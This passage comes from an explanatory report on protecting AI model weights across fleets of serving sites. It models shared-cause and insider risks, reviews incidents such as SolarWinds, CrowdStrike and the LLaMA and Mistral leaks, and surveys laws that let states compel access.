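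Replacing keys more often reduces c without changing the local risks. β is a poor measure of this progress when it is close to 1. If more frequent replacement halves the illustrative c from 5% to 2.5%, the risk to a fleet of 20 sites nearly halves, but β falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%.

### Hardware storage and approval by several people

The Board also recommends keeping signing keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules, which sign tokens on request but are designed never to release the key. Intruders who take over a server with permission to use the module can still request signatures, but only while they have access to that server. The module's log can also show what it signed. The Board accepts that such devices may not be practical in some very large systems. Isolating keys, like replacing them frequently, lowers c but does not reduce the risks at individual sites,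 so β falls only a little if it starts close to 1.

For rare and dangerous actions, such as exporting the full weights or creating a new signing key, an owner can require several people to agree. Suppose five people can authorise an export, and each independently has an illustrative 1% chance a year of losing control of their account to a thief. If one person can approve an export alone, the thief has a 4.9% chance a year of getting approval. That chance falls to 0.1% if two people must agree, and to 0.001% if three must.

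Those gains shrink if the approvers share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of each person's risk comes from the system that manages all five of their phones. The chance is then 0.18% with two approvers and 0.10% with three, and even requiring all five would not get it below 0.1%. The rule reduces c, but the approvers have their own β, which the owner should keep low by giving them different devices and login methods.

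Machines need new tokens all day, so people can't approve every one. The weights are therefore safer only if no token is enough by itself to start an export. The hackers who had Microsoft's 2016 key could have forged a token for a program that already had permission to read the data, and no approver would have seen a request.

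## Software, hardware and update channels that every site shares

A serious flaw in the software that handles the weights can let a thief take them without stealing a key. Each replica has to hold the weights in a form it can compute with, so an intruder who controls the machine it runs on can usually read them. Most sites in a fleet probably run much the same software on a few kinds of chip, so a flaw at one site is likely to exist at many others.

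### Layers that most sites have in common

The programs on a server depend on one another in layers, which engineers call a stack. The table lists five layers of a typical serving stack, along with the pipeline that updates it.

| Layer | What it does | How far one flaw can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software, such as vLLM | Loads the weights and answers requests | Every replica that runs the same version |
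| Container runtime | Keeps the programs on a node apart from one another | Every node with the same version, often at several cloud providers |
| Orchestration, such as Kubernetes | Decides which node runs which program | Every group of nodes managed by the same software |
| Virtualisation | Divides a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers | Usually one provider's servers |
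| Accelerator drivers and firmware | Control the chips that run the model | Every node with the same kind of chip, whoever owns the building |
| Deployment pipeline | Builds new versions of the software and sends them out | Every site that accepts its updates |

For the first five, an attacker who knows of a flaw still has to reach a site and exploit the flaw before the owner installs a fix. A compromised pipeline is worse because the owner's own systems deliver the attack. In the shock model, r (the chance that a given site is exposed) may be well below 1 for a flaw but close to 1 for a malicious update.

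A compromise of the lower layers can undo protections in the upper ones. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the arrangement of the weights in memory so that someone who copies the raw memory can't easily reassemble them. They accept that this won't stop an intruder who has taken over the operating system, the virtualisation layer or the firmware.

Identical software is a stronger coupling factor than most in machinery, because every copy of a program contains exactly the same mistakes, whereas pumps of the same design wear out at different times. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted Humphreys' β checklist to the control software of nuclear plants and raised its maximum from 30% to 99.9%. The new maximum is above the 98% at which shared causes dominate in a fleet of 50 sites, but it is a judgement, because there are few records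 of software failing from shared causes. Shorthill and colleagues also note that a flaw has no effect until something triggers it, so copies that run under different conditions may not all fail together.

### SolarWinds: a malicious update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 the company unknowingly sent customers updates that contained a back door, a hidden way in. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, the intruders worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service and may have entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019.

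SolarWinds found that the attackers had tampered with the system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program. They had left the source code itself alone, so a review of it would have found nothing wrong. The updates with the back door came out between March and June 2020. Nobody raised the alarm until the security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own network that autumn.

Far fewer organisations lost data than received the update. Krebs on Security (2020) cited a company filing that put the number of Orion users at about 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers. Up to 18,000 downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of those 18,000, or under 0.6%.

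The difference had three causes. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the back door couldn't contact the intruders. Among the rest, the intruders concentrated on a few valuable targets, such as federal agencies.

Only the first two reasons would help an owner of model weights. Orion's customers held different secrets, so the intruders had to choose whose to steal. The sites in a fleet hold copies of the same weights, so a thief who ignores 99% of them can still take the weights from one of the others.

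Suppose a malicious update has an independent 40% chance of working at each site. The chance that it works somewhere is 40% with one site, 92% with five and 99% with ten, so the first few sites account for nearly all the risk. Outcomes at one owner's sites would probably be more alike than if they were independent, because the sites follow the same rules on installing updates and blocking outgoing connections. Sharing rules also makes a strict rule on outgoing connections a good defence, since it can protect the whole fleet. A replica has to send answers to users, but it should rarely need to contact an unfamiliar address.

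### A flaw in many AI clouds at once

Sites that belong to different companies can also share a flaw. Operators often run AI programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects these containers to Nvidia's accelerators. In 2025 the security company Wiz found a flaw in the toolkit that could give a program in a container full control of the server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that AI services at all the major cloud providers depended on the toolkit. If several customers shared a server, one could have used the flaw to reach the others' data and models.

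Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the flaw, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The estimate doesn't measure how many were broken into. The share with the flaw was probably higher among sites that serve AI models, because many cloud environments have no accelerators and no use for the toolkit. Sites that run only on Google's or Amazon's own chips wouldn't have needed it either.

Wiz reported the flaw to Nvidia on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its security bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July. RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates could not have helped during that time, because owners had no bulletin to act on, but other precautions could have. Wiz advises operators to supplement containers with a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Owners who kept other customers' programs off their nodes would also have been much less exposed.

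### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes

An accident in July 2024 showed how quickly a shared update channel can affect millions of computers. The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

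CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update went through a faster channel that had no such stages because it was meant for responding to new kinds of attack. An automatic check missed the error because the check itself had a bug. Afterwards, CrowdStrike promised to send updates on this channel to a small group of machines first and then to gradually larger groups.

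This was an outage, not a theft, so CrowdStrike and its customers could undo most of it. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Releasing updates in stages also protects availability better than it protects secrecy. If the first few machines crash, the owner will notice and stop the release. A back door may cause no symptoms, as with Orion, and if the first few machines hold real weights, a thief can steal them from those machines alone. An owner could try each update first on machines that hold false weights and watch for unexpected outgoing traffic. Malicious code that waits a few weeks before acting could still pass this trial, and a longer trial would delay urgent fixes.

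### The monoculture debate

Security experts have long disagreed about whether so much sharing is wise. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft Windows had become a monoculture, like a region where every farm grows the same crop. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and a worm (a program that spreads by itself) could attack nearly all of these computers through the same flaw. They argued that spare computers protect against random faults but do little against an attack that can reach every spare, so they recommended using more than one kind of computer.

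Schneier, who made the argument with six co-authors, later found weaknesses in it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and antivirus software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems well also takes more expertise than running one. The objection that matters most for secrecy is that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so adding a second system opens the network to attacks on either.

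*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop held for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The participants distinguished three kinds of attack. Identical software helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully. It makes attacks on software flaws worse, because one flaw exposes every machine. Varied software makes it easier to attack machines that trust one another, because an intruder can enter through whichever machine has a suitable flaw and move on to the rest. The participants had no figures for how common each kind of attack was.

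A fleet with several stacks has this last problem even if its sites don't trust one another. An intruder who gets into one site doesn't need to reach the others, because that site holds the weights.

Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about attacks that spread across millions of ordinary computers. They thought society could protect unique and valuable targets by concentrating skilled people around them. Model weights are such a target, so the 2003 argument for diversity does not directly apply to them.

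### Several stacks, several chances of theft

Suppose an owner divides a fleet among g stacks that have nothing in common, and each stack has a yearly chance c of a compromise through something its sites share. Leaving local risks aside, the chance that at least one stack fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − c)^g

The chance that all of them fail in the same year is c^g. The table uses an illustrative c of 5%.

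| Stacks (g) | At least one fails | All fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.013% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |

The middle column is the relevant one for keeping a secret, and the last column is for keeping a service running. The formula doesn't include the number of sites, so an owner who splits 20 sites between two stacks nearly doubles the shared risk without adding any sites.

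Each stack's risk would have to fall to about c/g to break even. This could happen if attackers split a fixed amount of effort equally among the stacks. But a thief who needs only one copy has good reason to concentrate on the stack that looks weakest.

Diversity does help secrecy when an attacker has to defeat every version. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. If an intruder had, say, a 1% chance of tampering with each environment independently, the chance of tampering with all three would be one in a million. An owner of model weights could build its serving software the same way and run the one checked build at every site.

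Another way to diversify software is to rearrange each copy of a program at random, so that an attack prepared for one copy usually crashes the next instead of compromising it. The Air Force workshop counted these crashes as a drawback because military systems have to stay available, but an owner of weights would usually prefer a crashed replica to a stolen one. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concludes that a monoculture combined with this kind of automated diversity is a sensible defence.

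The protection only makes each attempt unlikely to work, however, so the number of attempts matters. An attack with a one-in-1,000 chance of working on each copy, for example, has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts. It would probably cause hundreds of crashes first, which the owner should notice.

### One model, several cloud providers

A developer that sells a model through several clouds, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, ends up with several stacks even if it isn't trying to diversify, because each provider has its own virtualisation, management software and administrators. Other components, such as the developer's pipeline and serving software, may be the same everywhere.

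Each site therefore belongs to two common-cause groups, one for what the whole fleet shares and one for what a single provider's sites share. Shorthill and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor model that allows such overlaps. In the floor model, let c₀ be the yearly chance of a compromise through something the whole fleet shares, and c₁ the chance through something that only one provider's sites share. With g providers, n sites and a local risk of q per site:

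P = 1 − (1 − c₀)(1 − c₁)^g (1 − q)ⁿ

The table compares two ways of dividing a shared risk of about 5%, keeping the fleet at 60 sites with an illustrative q of 0.02%.

| Providers | Most shared risk is fleet-wide (c₀ = 4%, c₁ = 1%) | Most shared risk is the provider's (c₀ = 1%, c₁ = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 13.5% |

Doubling the fleet to 120 sites at a single provider would raise the total risk to only 7.2%. Moving half of the original 60 sites to a second provider raises it far more, as the last column shows, even though the number of sites stays the same. An owner who secures its own pipeline lowers c₀ and the total risk, but a larger share of the remaining risk then comes from the number of providers.

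Counting providers gives only a rough value for g. A flaw like the one in Nvidia's toolkit belongs in c₀ if every provider uses the same tool, so a provider adds less new risk the more software it shares with the others. One provider can also count as two groups if, for example, separate teams run its ordinary and government regions on different software.

Developers still have good reasons to use several providers. Some customers already rent from one of them, accelerators are scarce, and a second provider protects against outages. If the second provider is only a backup, the developer could keep its software ready there but load the weights only during an outage. If the weights were there for 18 days a year, for example, they would add about a twentieth of the risk of keeping them there all year. The reduction in risk would be smaller if an intruder were already inside and waiting.

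### The case for one well-guarded stack

So far each stack has had the same c, whether the owner runs one or four. This assumption overstates the benefit of diversity, because a team that maintains one stack can review it more thoroughly and fix it faster than a team that maintains several.

As an illustration, suppose a serious flaw appears in each stack once every two years on average. Each day until the owner installs a fix, attackers have a 0.2% chance of using the flaw to reach the weights. If the owner has only one stack and fixes it within three days, the yearly risk of theft is about 0.3%. If it adds a second stack that it knows less well and takes 30 days to fix, the total rises to about 3.2%. More than 90% of that risk comes from the second stack, even if only a few sites use it.

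Popular software also attracts outside reviewers. Wiz's researchers had found a similar flaw in Nvidia's toolkit the year before, and they say they keep returning to it because so much of the industry depends on it. But its popularity also attracts attackers, and both flaws remained after years of wide use. An owner can instead standardise its fleet on private serving software, which is harder for outsiders to study, but then only its own staff and the testers it hires will look for mistakes.

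### When attackers improve everywhere at once

A sudden rise in attackers' abilities can raise the hazard rate at every site at once, whichever stack the site runs. Unlike a malicious update, it doesn't compromise the sites by itself.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured one such rise in December 2026, when it tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's design had passed a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol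 failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the results can't supply a value of p for a guarded data centre. They do show a large change from one model to the next under similar conditions. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

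Tests on real software and hardware also show a jump, but a smaller one. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, which may be closest to what a thief would face at a well-defended site.

Safeguards on the leading models may delay criminals, but probably not for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in its 2025 evaluations that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, and it later found smaller gaps. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

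Suppose a jump triples every hazard rate in the floor model for a fleet of 20 sites, with the earlier illustrative values of 5% for c and 0.02% for q. The total yearly risk rises from 5.4% to 15.3%. Local risk still overtakes shared risk at about 250 sites, because both hazard rates tripled.

A real jump in attackers' abilities would probably be less even, because better hacking tools help little with burglary. If only c tripled, the crossover would move to about 750 sites and the size of the fleet would matter less. Cheap automated attacks could instead make fleet size matter more. At $50 an attempt, a thief could try all 1,000 sites of a large fleet for $50,000 and find local mistakes that no human would have had time to look for, which would make shared alarms essential.

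The layers of defence inside a site are especially sensitive to such a jump. In the earlier example, four independent layers that each had a 10% chance of failing all failed in 0.01% of attacks. If the jump raises each layer's chance of failing to 30%, all four fail in 0.81% of attacks, an 81-fold increase. With a β of 0.1, the share rises only from about 1% to 3.5%.

Owners can use the same AI models to search their own software for flaws, and a developer can start before it releases a new model to anyone else. This favours a common stack, because one fix protects every site. An owner with three stacks has to search and repair all three before attackers get access to an equally capable model.

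## Staff, contractors and partners who can reach a copy

Some people can copy the weights without exploiting a flaw, because their work requires access. An engineer who debugs the serving software may be able to read the weights at every site, while an administrator at a customer's own data centre may be able to read them only there. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Many of these insiders mean no harm, but their mistakes or careless habits help outsiders get in.

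### Central and local staff

Let m be the number of people who can reach a copy of the weights:

m = m₀ + kn

Here m₀ is the number of central staff, who can reach the weights anywhere in the fleet, and k is the number of local staff at each of n sites, who can reach only the copy there. Contractors count too, because what matters is a person's access and not who employs them. Suppose each person independently carries the same small chance r that someone steals the weights through their access in a given year. The thief could be that person or an outsider who has taken over their laptop. The chance of at least one theft is then:

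P = 1 − (1 − r)^(m₀ + kn)

The table uses an illustrative m₀ of 100 and r of 0.02%.

| Sites (n) | P with one local person per site | Local share of staff | P with ten local people per site | Local share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 9% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 50 | 3.0% | 33% | 11.3% | 83% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 67% | 34.3% | 95% |

Local staff outnumber central staff once n exceeds m₀/k. That happens above 100 sites if each has one local person, or above ten sites if each has ten. Below that threshold, the number of sites has little effect on the risk.

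Any one of the central staff could expose every site, which makes them a shared cause. The risk from them is 2.0% whether the fleet has ten sites or 200, so it belongs in c in the floor model, while the risk from local staff belongs in q. With 50 sites and one local person at each, halving the central staff cuts the total risk from 3.0% to 2.0%, while closing half the sites cuts it only to 2.5%. With ten local people at each of the 50 sites, closing half the sites cuts the total from 11.3% to 6.8%, while halving the central staff cuts it only to 10.4%.

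### Authority over the weights and presence near them

The formula treats everyone alike, but an engineer with permission to copy the weights is more dangerous than a technician who replaces failed parts. The engineer only has to misuse that permission, while the technician is near the hardware but would still have to get past encryption and other protections. People who can change the code that handles the weights also have authority over them, and RAND would restrict changes to that code in much the same way as access to the weights.

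Suppose each central engineer carries a risk r₀ and each local technician a risk r₁. Local staff then contribute more than central staff when:

n > m₀r₀ / (kr₁)

If a technician's risk, r₁, is a hundredth of an engineer's, r₀, ten technicians at a site add as much risk as a tenth of an engineer. With 100 central engineers, the number of sites at which technicians add as much risk as the engineers rises from ten to 1,000. An owner can therefore staff a new site fully at little extra risk, as long as nobody there gets authority over the weights.

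Central staff can't remotely maintain machines in a customer's building that has no link to outside networks, so someone on site has to do it. How much risk that person adds depends on whether the supplier has prevented maintenance staff from accessing the weights. Local staff may also come under pressure from their own government.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company has to cut the number of people with authority over the weights to the low tens. At SL2, RAND allows the whole relevant development team to have access. At SL3, it limits direct access to 50 people and copying to 20, and allows 100 people to run any code on the weights with a cap on output.

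At the illustrative r of 0.02%, the yearly risk is 0.4% with 20 people, 2.0% with 100 and 9.5% with 500. The case for giving only a few people access is strong if r is the same for everyone and hard to reduce. But fewer people can then do work that needs the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging, and for studying how a model works inside, gives its users full access to the weights.

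RAND would ease this conflict by restricting what people can do with the weights. When the risk is low, it is close to m × r, so 200 people who each pose a tenth of the usual risk are about as safe as 20 who each pose the usual risk. The two camps may therefore disagree less about headcount than about how far restrictions can lower r, which nobody seems to have measured.

At SL3, permissions also have to expire and be renewed. If 100 engineers each have access for a tenth of the year, a thief who takes over one of their laptops at random has a 10% chance of finding an active permission. Expiry protects less against an engineer who plans a theft, because the engineer can wait for the next permission.

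### Using the weights without being able to copy them

RAND describes three kinds of restricted access. In the first, staff can use only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's reply. In the second, they can run their own code on a server that limits how much data can leave it. In the third, they can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

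Functions need careful review, because even one that returns a single weight per call can expose all the weights if a program calls it repeatedly.

Limits on output lower r by making the weights slower to remove. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 accounts. By its earlier rule of thumb, the owner of a one-terabyte model should assume that 100 gigabytes would be enough to be useful to a thief. One researcher would need more than eight years to take that much. Ten working together would need ten months, and a thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

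A cap on everyone's combined output removes the advantage of working together. RAND gives the example of a total below 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model that is ten gigabytes, so taking 100 gigabytes would need at least ten years, however many people joined in. But 50 researchers sharing that total would get only about 17 megabytes a month each, a sixtieth of the individual quota. An owner probably can't have both the generous quota and the strict total, which helps to explain why the experts disagreed sharply about whether output caps interfere with legitimate work.

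### Two-person approval

At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. If m people can act as approvers and each independently turns dishonest, or loses control of their account, with probability r in a given year, the chance that this happens to at least two of them is approximately:

[m(m − 1)/2] × r²

The first part of the formula is the number of possible pairs. The table again uses an r of 0.02%.

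| People who can approve | Risk if one is enough | Risk if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.0008% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 0.08% |

With 100 people, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 100. The figures probably overstate the remaining risk, because two dishonest employees would also have to find each other. But doubling the number of approvers roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so an owner who adopts the rule still has good reason to keep the group small.

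Collusion removes much of the gain. Suppose a dishonest employee has a 10% chance of getting a colleague to approve a harmful change, whether by bribing them, relying on friendship or describing the change misleadingly. With 100 people, the risk is then about 0.2%, ten times the figure in the table.

Recruiting an employee may be easier than expected because, as RAND points out, a foreign agency doesn't have to reveal who it is or what it wants. If an employee thinks the company is too secretive, or that AI is advancing too fast, the agency can tell them a story that fits those views. It could persuade several like-minded colleagues with the same story, so their chances of being recruited aren't independent.

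One stolen laptop can also defeat the rule if its owner can override it. RAND warns about "force submit" buttons and about people who can edit files directly without going through the approval system. If five of the 100 people have this power, a thief needs only one of their laptops, and that alone creates a risk of 0.1%.

A thief who controls several laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from another while everyone is asleep. At SL4, RAND therefore requires a delay, such as 24 hours, between proposing a change and approving it, so that other people have time to see it.

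### Copies that partners hold

The two best-known leaks of model weights happened after the owners had given copies to outsiders. In one case, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to the complete weights on the message board 4chan. Many people outside Meta already had the files, so the leak did not require a break-in at the company's data centres.

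The other leak, in January 2024, was of a model from the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had released it. The leaked file was a watermarked, lower-precision copy of an older model, but it still performed well enough to attract wide attention. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief can make do with much less than the full file.

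In both cases, the number of outside holders mattered more than the number of sites the owner ran. If, for illustration, each partner with a copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 9.6% with ten partners and 39.5% with 50. A watermark can help the owner identify which partner leaked the weights, and may deter some people, but it can't recover them.

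The two leaks are a poor guide to how often a closed model would leak from a partner's data centre. Meta handed researchers files that they could copy freely, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model quite openly. A company that hosts a closed model today may run it on machines whose contents its own staff can't easily read.

At RAND's SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected systems that hold them. Under these rules, a developer can sell a model through another company's data centres only if that company's employees cannot read the weights.

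If a partner's staff can read the weights, the developer has to count them along with its own staff who have access. Suppose a second cloud provider has 60 engineers who can reach the weights at any of its sites. Signing a contract with that provider adds as many people as opening 60 sites with one authorised person at each, even if the provider starts with a single site. The developer may not know how many such engineers the provider has.

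### Employees who took secrets, or allegedly tried to

The clearest case of an insider stealing from a leading AI developer involved documents, not weights. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to use in building a startup in China.

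Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would total 0.2 gigabytes, or 1/5,000 the size of a one-terabyte model. The case shows that an employee can take documents for months, but a limit on outgoing data that would stop a theft of weights might not block transfers this small.

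In another case, still unproven, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former researcher in August 2025, alleging that the researcher stole trade secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. The complaint claims that the researcher admitted the theft in writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden microphone. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. It had been there for about two days. Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who had no authority to use the room, installed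 it.

OpenAI fired the engineer. It said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted, and no public account establishes that any recording left the building. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison (Ifeng, *OpenAI Conference Room Bugging Case*, 2026, relaying the Wall Street Journal). By 25 November the engineer was free on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

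If the allegation is true, someone was on site without authority to access the weights. A microphone in a meeting room can't copy terabytes of weights, but it could record conversations about who has access to them or how the company protects them, which could help someone steal them later.

### Why nobody has a good value for r

There seems to be no published estimate of how often people with access to model weights steal them or let someone else do so. RAND scores methods such as bribery and extortion from 1 to 5 for how feasible they are for different attackers, and expert opinions on them varied widely. Each score describes one operation against an average technology company, so it can't be converted into a yearly risk per employee.

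Counting cases doesn't work well either. Companies rarely publish how many people have access, and some cases never become known. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cases of Ding and the accused OpenAI engineer shouldn't be counted because neither involved a theft of weights, nor should the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, which came from outside the companies.

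Suppose that 1,000 people at several developers have had access for three years and that none has caused a theft. By the rule of three, r could still be as high as 0.1% a year. A company with 150 such people could then face a yearly risk anywhere from almost nothing to 14%. If developers notice only half of all thefts, the upper end rises to 26%.

An owner can still compare the risk from central and local staff without knowing r. If everyone carries the same risk, the crossover at m₀/k depends only on headcounts, which the owner can take from its access records. If local staff have less authority, the owner also needs a rough estimate of how much less risk each of them carries. Hired testers could help with this estimate by starting with a technician's access at one site and an engineer's at another.

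## What a new host country's laws add

Employees at a foreign site and the company that runs the building have to obey the host country's law. A government that wants a model's weights may therefore be able to get them through legal compulsion, which means using the law to force a company or its staff to give access to systems, keys or data. This risk belongs in the same total as burglary and hacking because a usable copy still leaves the owner's control, even though a local court wouldn't call it theft.

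### How a state can compel access

Officials can start with an order to the company that operates the model. If the company is foreign and refuses, they may turn to its local subsidiary, which has money and licences to lose. They can also order individual employees to help, under threat of fines or prison. Demanding decryption keys is useful if officials already have the encrypted files or expect to get them. They can seize the servers if they have a warrant.

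Of these routes, only seizure requires a site in the country. A company may already have a subsidiary and employees there from a sales office opened years before the site, and some laws apply to foreign companies that have neither.

Unlike a burglar, a state that makes a legal order usually has to tell someone at the company. The owner may then have time to challenge the order or stop serving the model in that country. The yearly chance of losing the weights this way is therefore a product:

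P(loss through law) = P(order for the weights) × P(usable copy, given an order)

If, for illustration, a country has a 2% annual chance of making such an order, and one order in four produces a usable copy, the annual risk is 0.5%. Whether an order produces a usable copy depends on what the owner has prepared. Deleting the local copy after an order arrives may be a crime, and officials who expect this can seize the machines without warning.

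### What the laws reach

Many access laws concern customers' messages and records, which do not include model weights. For example, the US CLOUD Act added a section to the US Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018). It requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customers' communications and records that they control, whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

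The weights on a developer's own machines don't relate to any customer, so the section probably doesn't cover them. But a developer that rents storage is a customer of the cloud provider, so the section might cover its files. If a French developer stored its weights in Paris with a US provider, a US court might be able to order the provider to hand them over. The Act changes little for US developers, because ordinary American warrants and subpoenas already apply to them.

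British law goes further. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with warrants. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. It can require the operator to remove any encryption the operator has applied to communications or data, and it can cover people and actions outside the UK.

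The notice alone doesn't entitle officials to any data; they need a separate authorisation for that. A warrant to interfere with equipment can cover any type of information, which could plausibly include weights. A cloud provider probably counts as a telecommunications operator, but it is less clear whether a model's developer does.

A local presence makes this power easier to enforce. As passed, section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the government enforce notices in court against people outside the UK if the notices relate to interception or communications data. It doesn't list notices that relate to equipment warrants, which are the most likely to matter for weights.

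Under an older law, the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted information, or are likely to, can demand the key from anyone they reasonably believe has it. The permitted reasons include national security, crime and the country's economic well-being. The law isn't limited to customers' data, so it would plausibly cover encrypted weights on a seized drive.

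Within a company, such a demand normally has to go to a director or other senior officer. It can go to a more junior employee if no senior officer is available, or if approaching one would defeat the demand's purpose. Keys used only to create electronic signatures are exempt. The exemption would cover the kind of signing key that hackers stole from Microsoft, but not a key that decrypts weights.

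The best-known use of the 2016 Act concerns customers' data. In early 2025, news outlets reported that Britain had ordered Apple to keep the ability to read files in its iCloud storage. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature stores decryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple can't read their files even if lawfully ordered to. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025 after receiving the British order. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users elsewhere could still turn it on in November 2026.

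Apple first sued in early 2025, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges of the tribunal hearing the dispute. That August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October, the Financial Times was reporting a new order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to admit. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

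The notice went to Apple as a company, so the number of data centres Apple used in Britain did not matter. Apple could also limit the notice's effect by changing its service in one country, but an owner of weights has no such option once a state has a copy.

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is broader. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand their help. Under Articles 16 and 17, officers with the right papers may enter restricted places, inspect or take files, and requisition buildings. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution.

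None of these articles is limited to customers' data, so they plausibly cover model weights. The law gives people a right to complain about abuses, but it doesn't mention a judge's approval. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* points out that the law, unlike similar Western laws, doesn't name the intelligence services. A company may therefore find it hard to tell whether an official who demands help is entitled to it.

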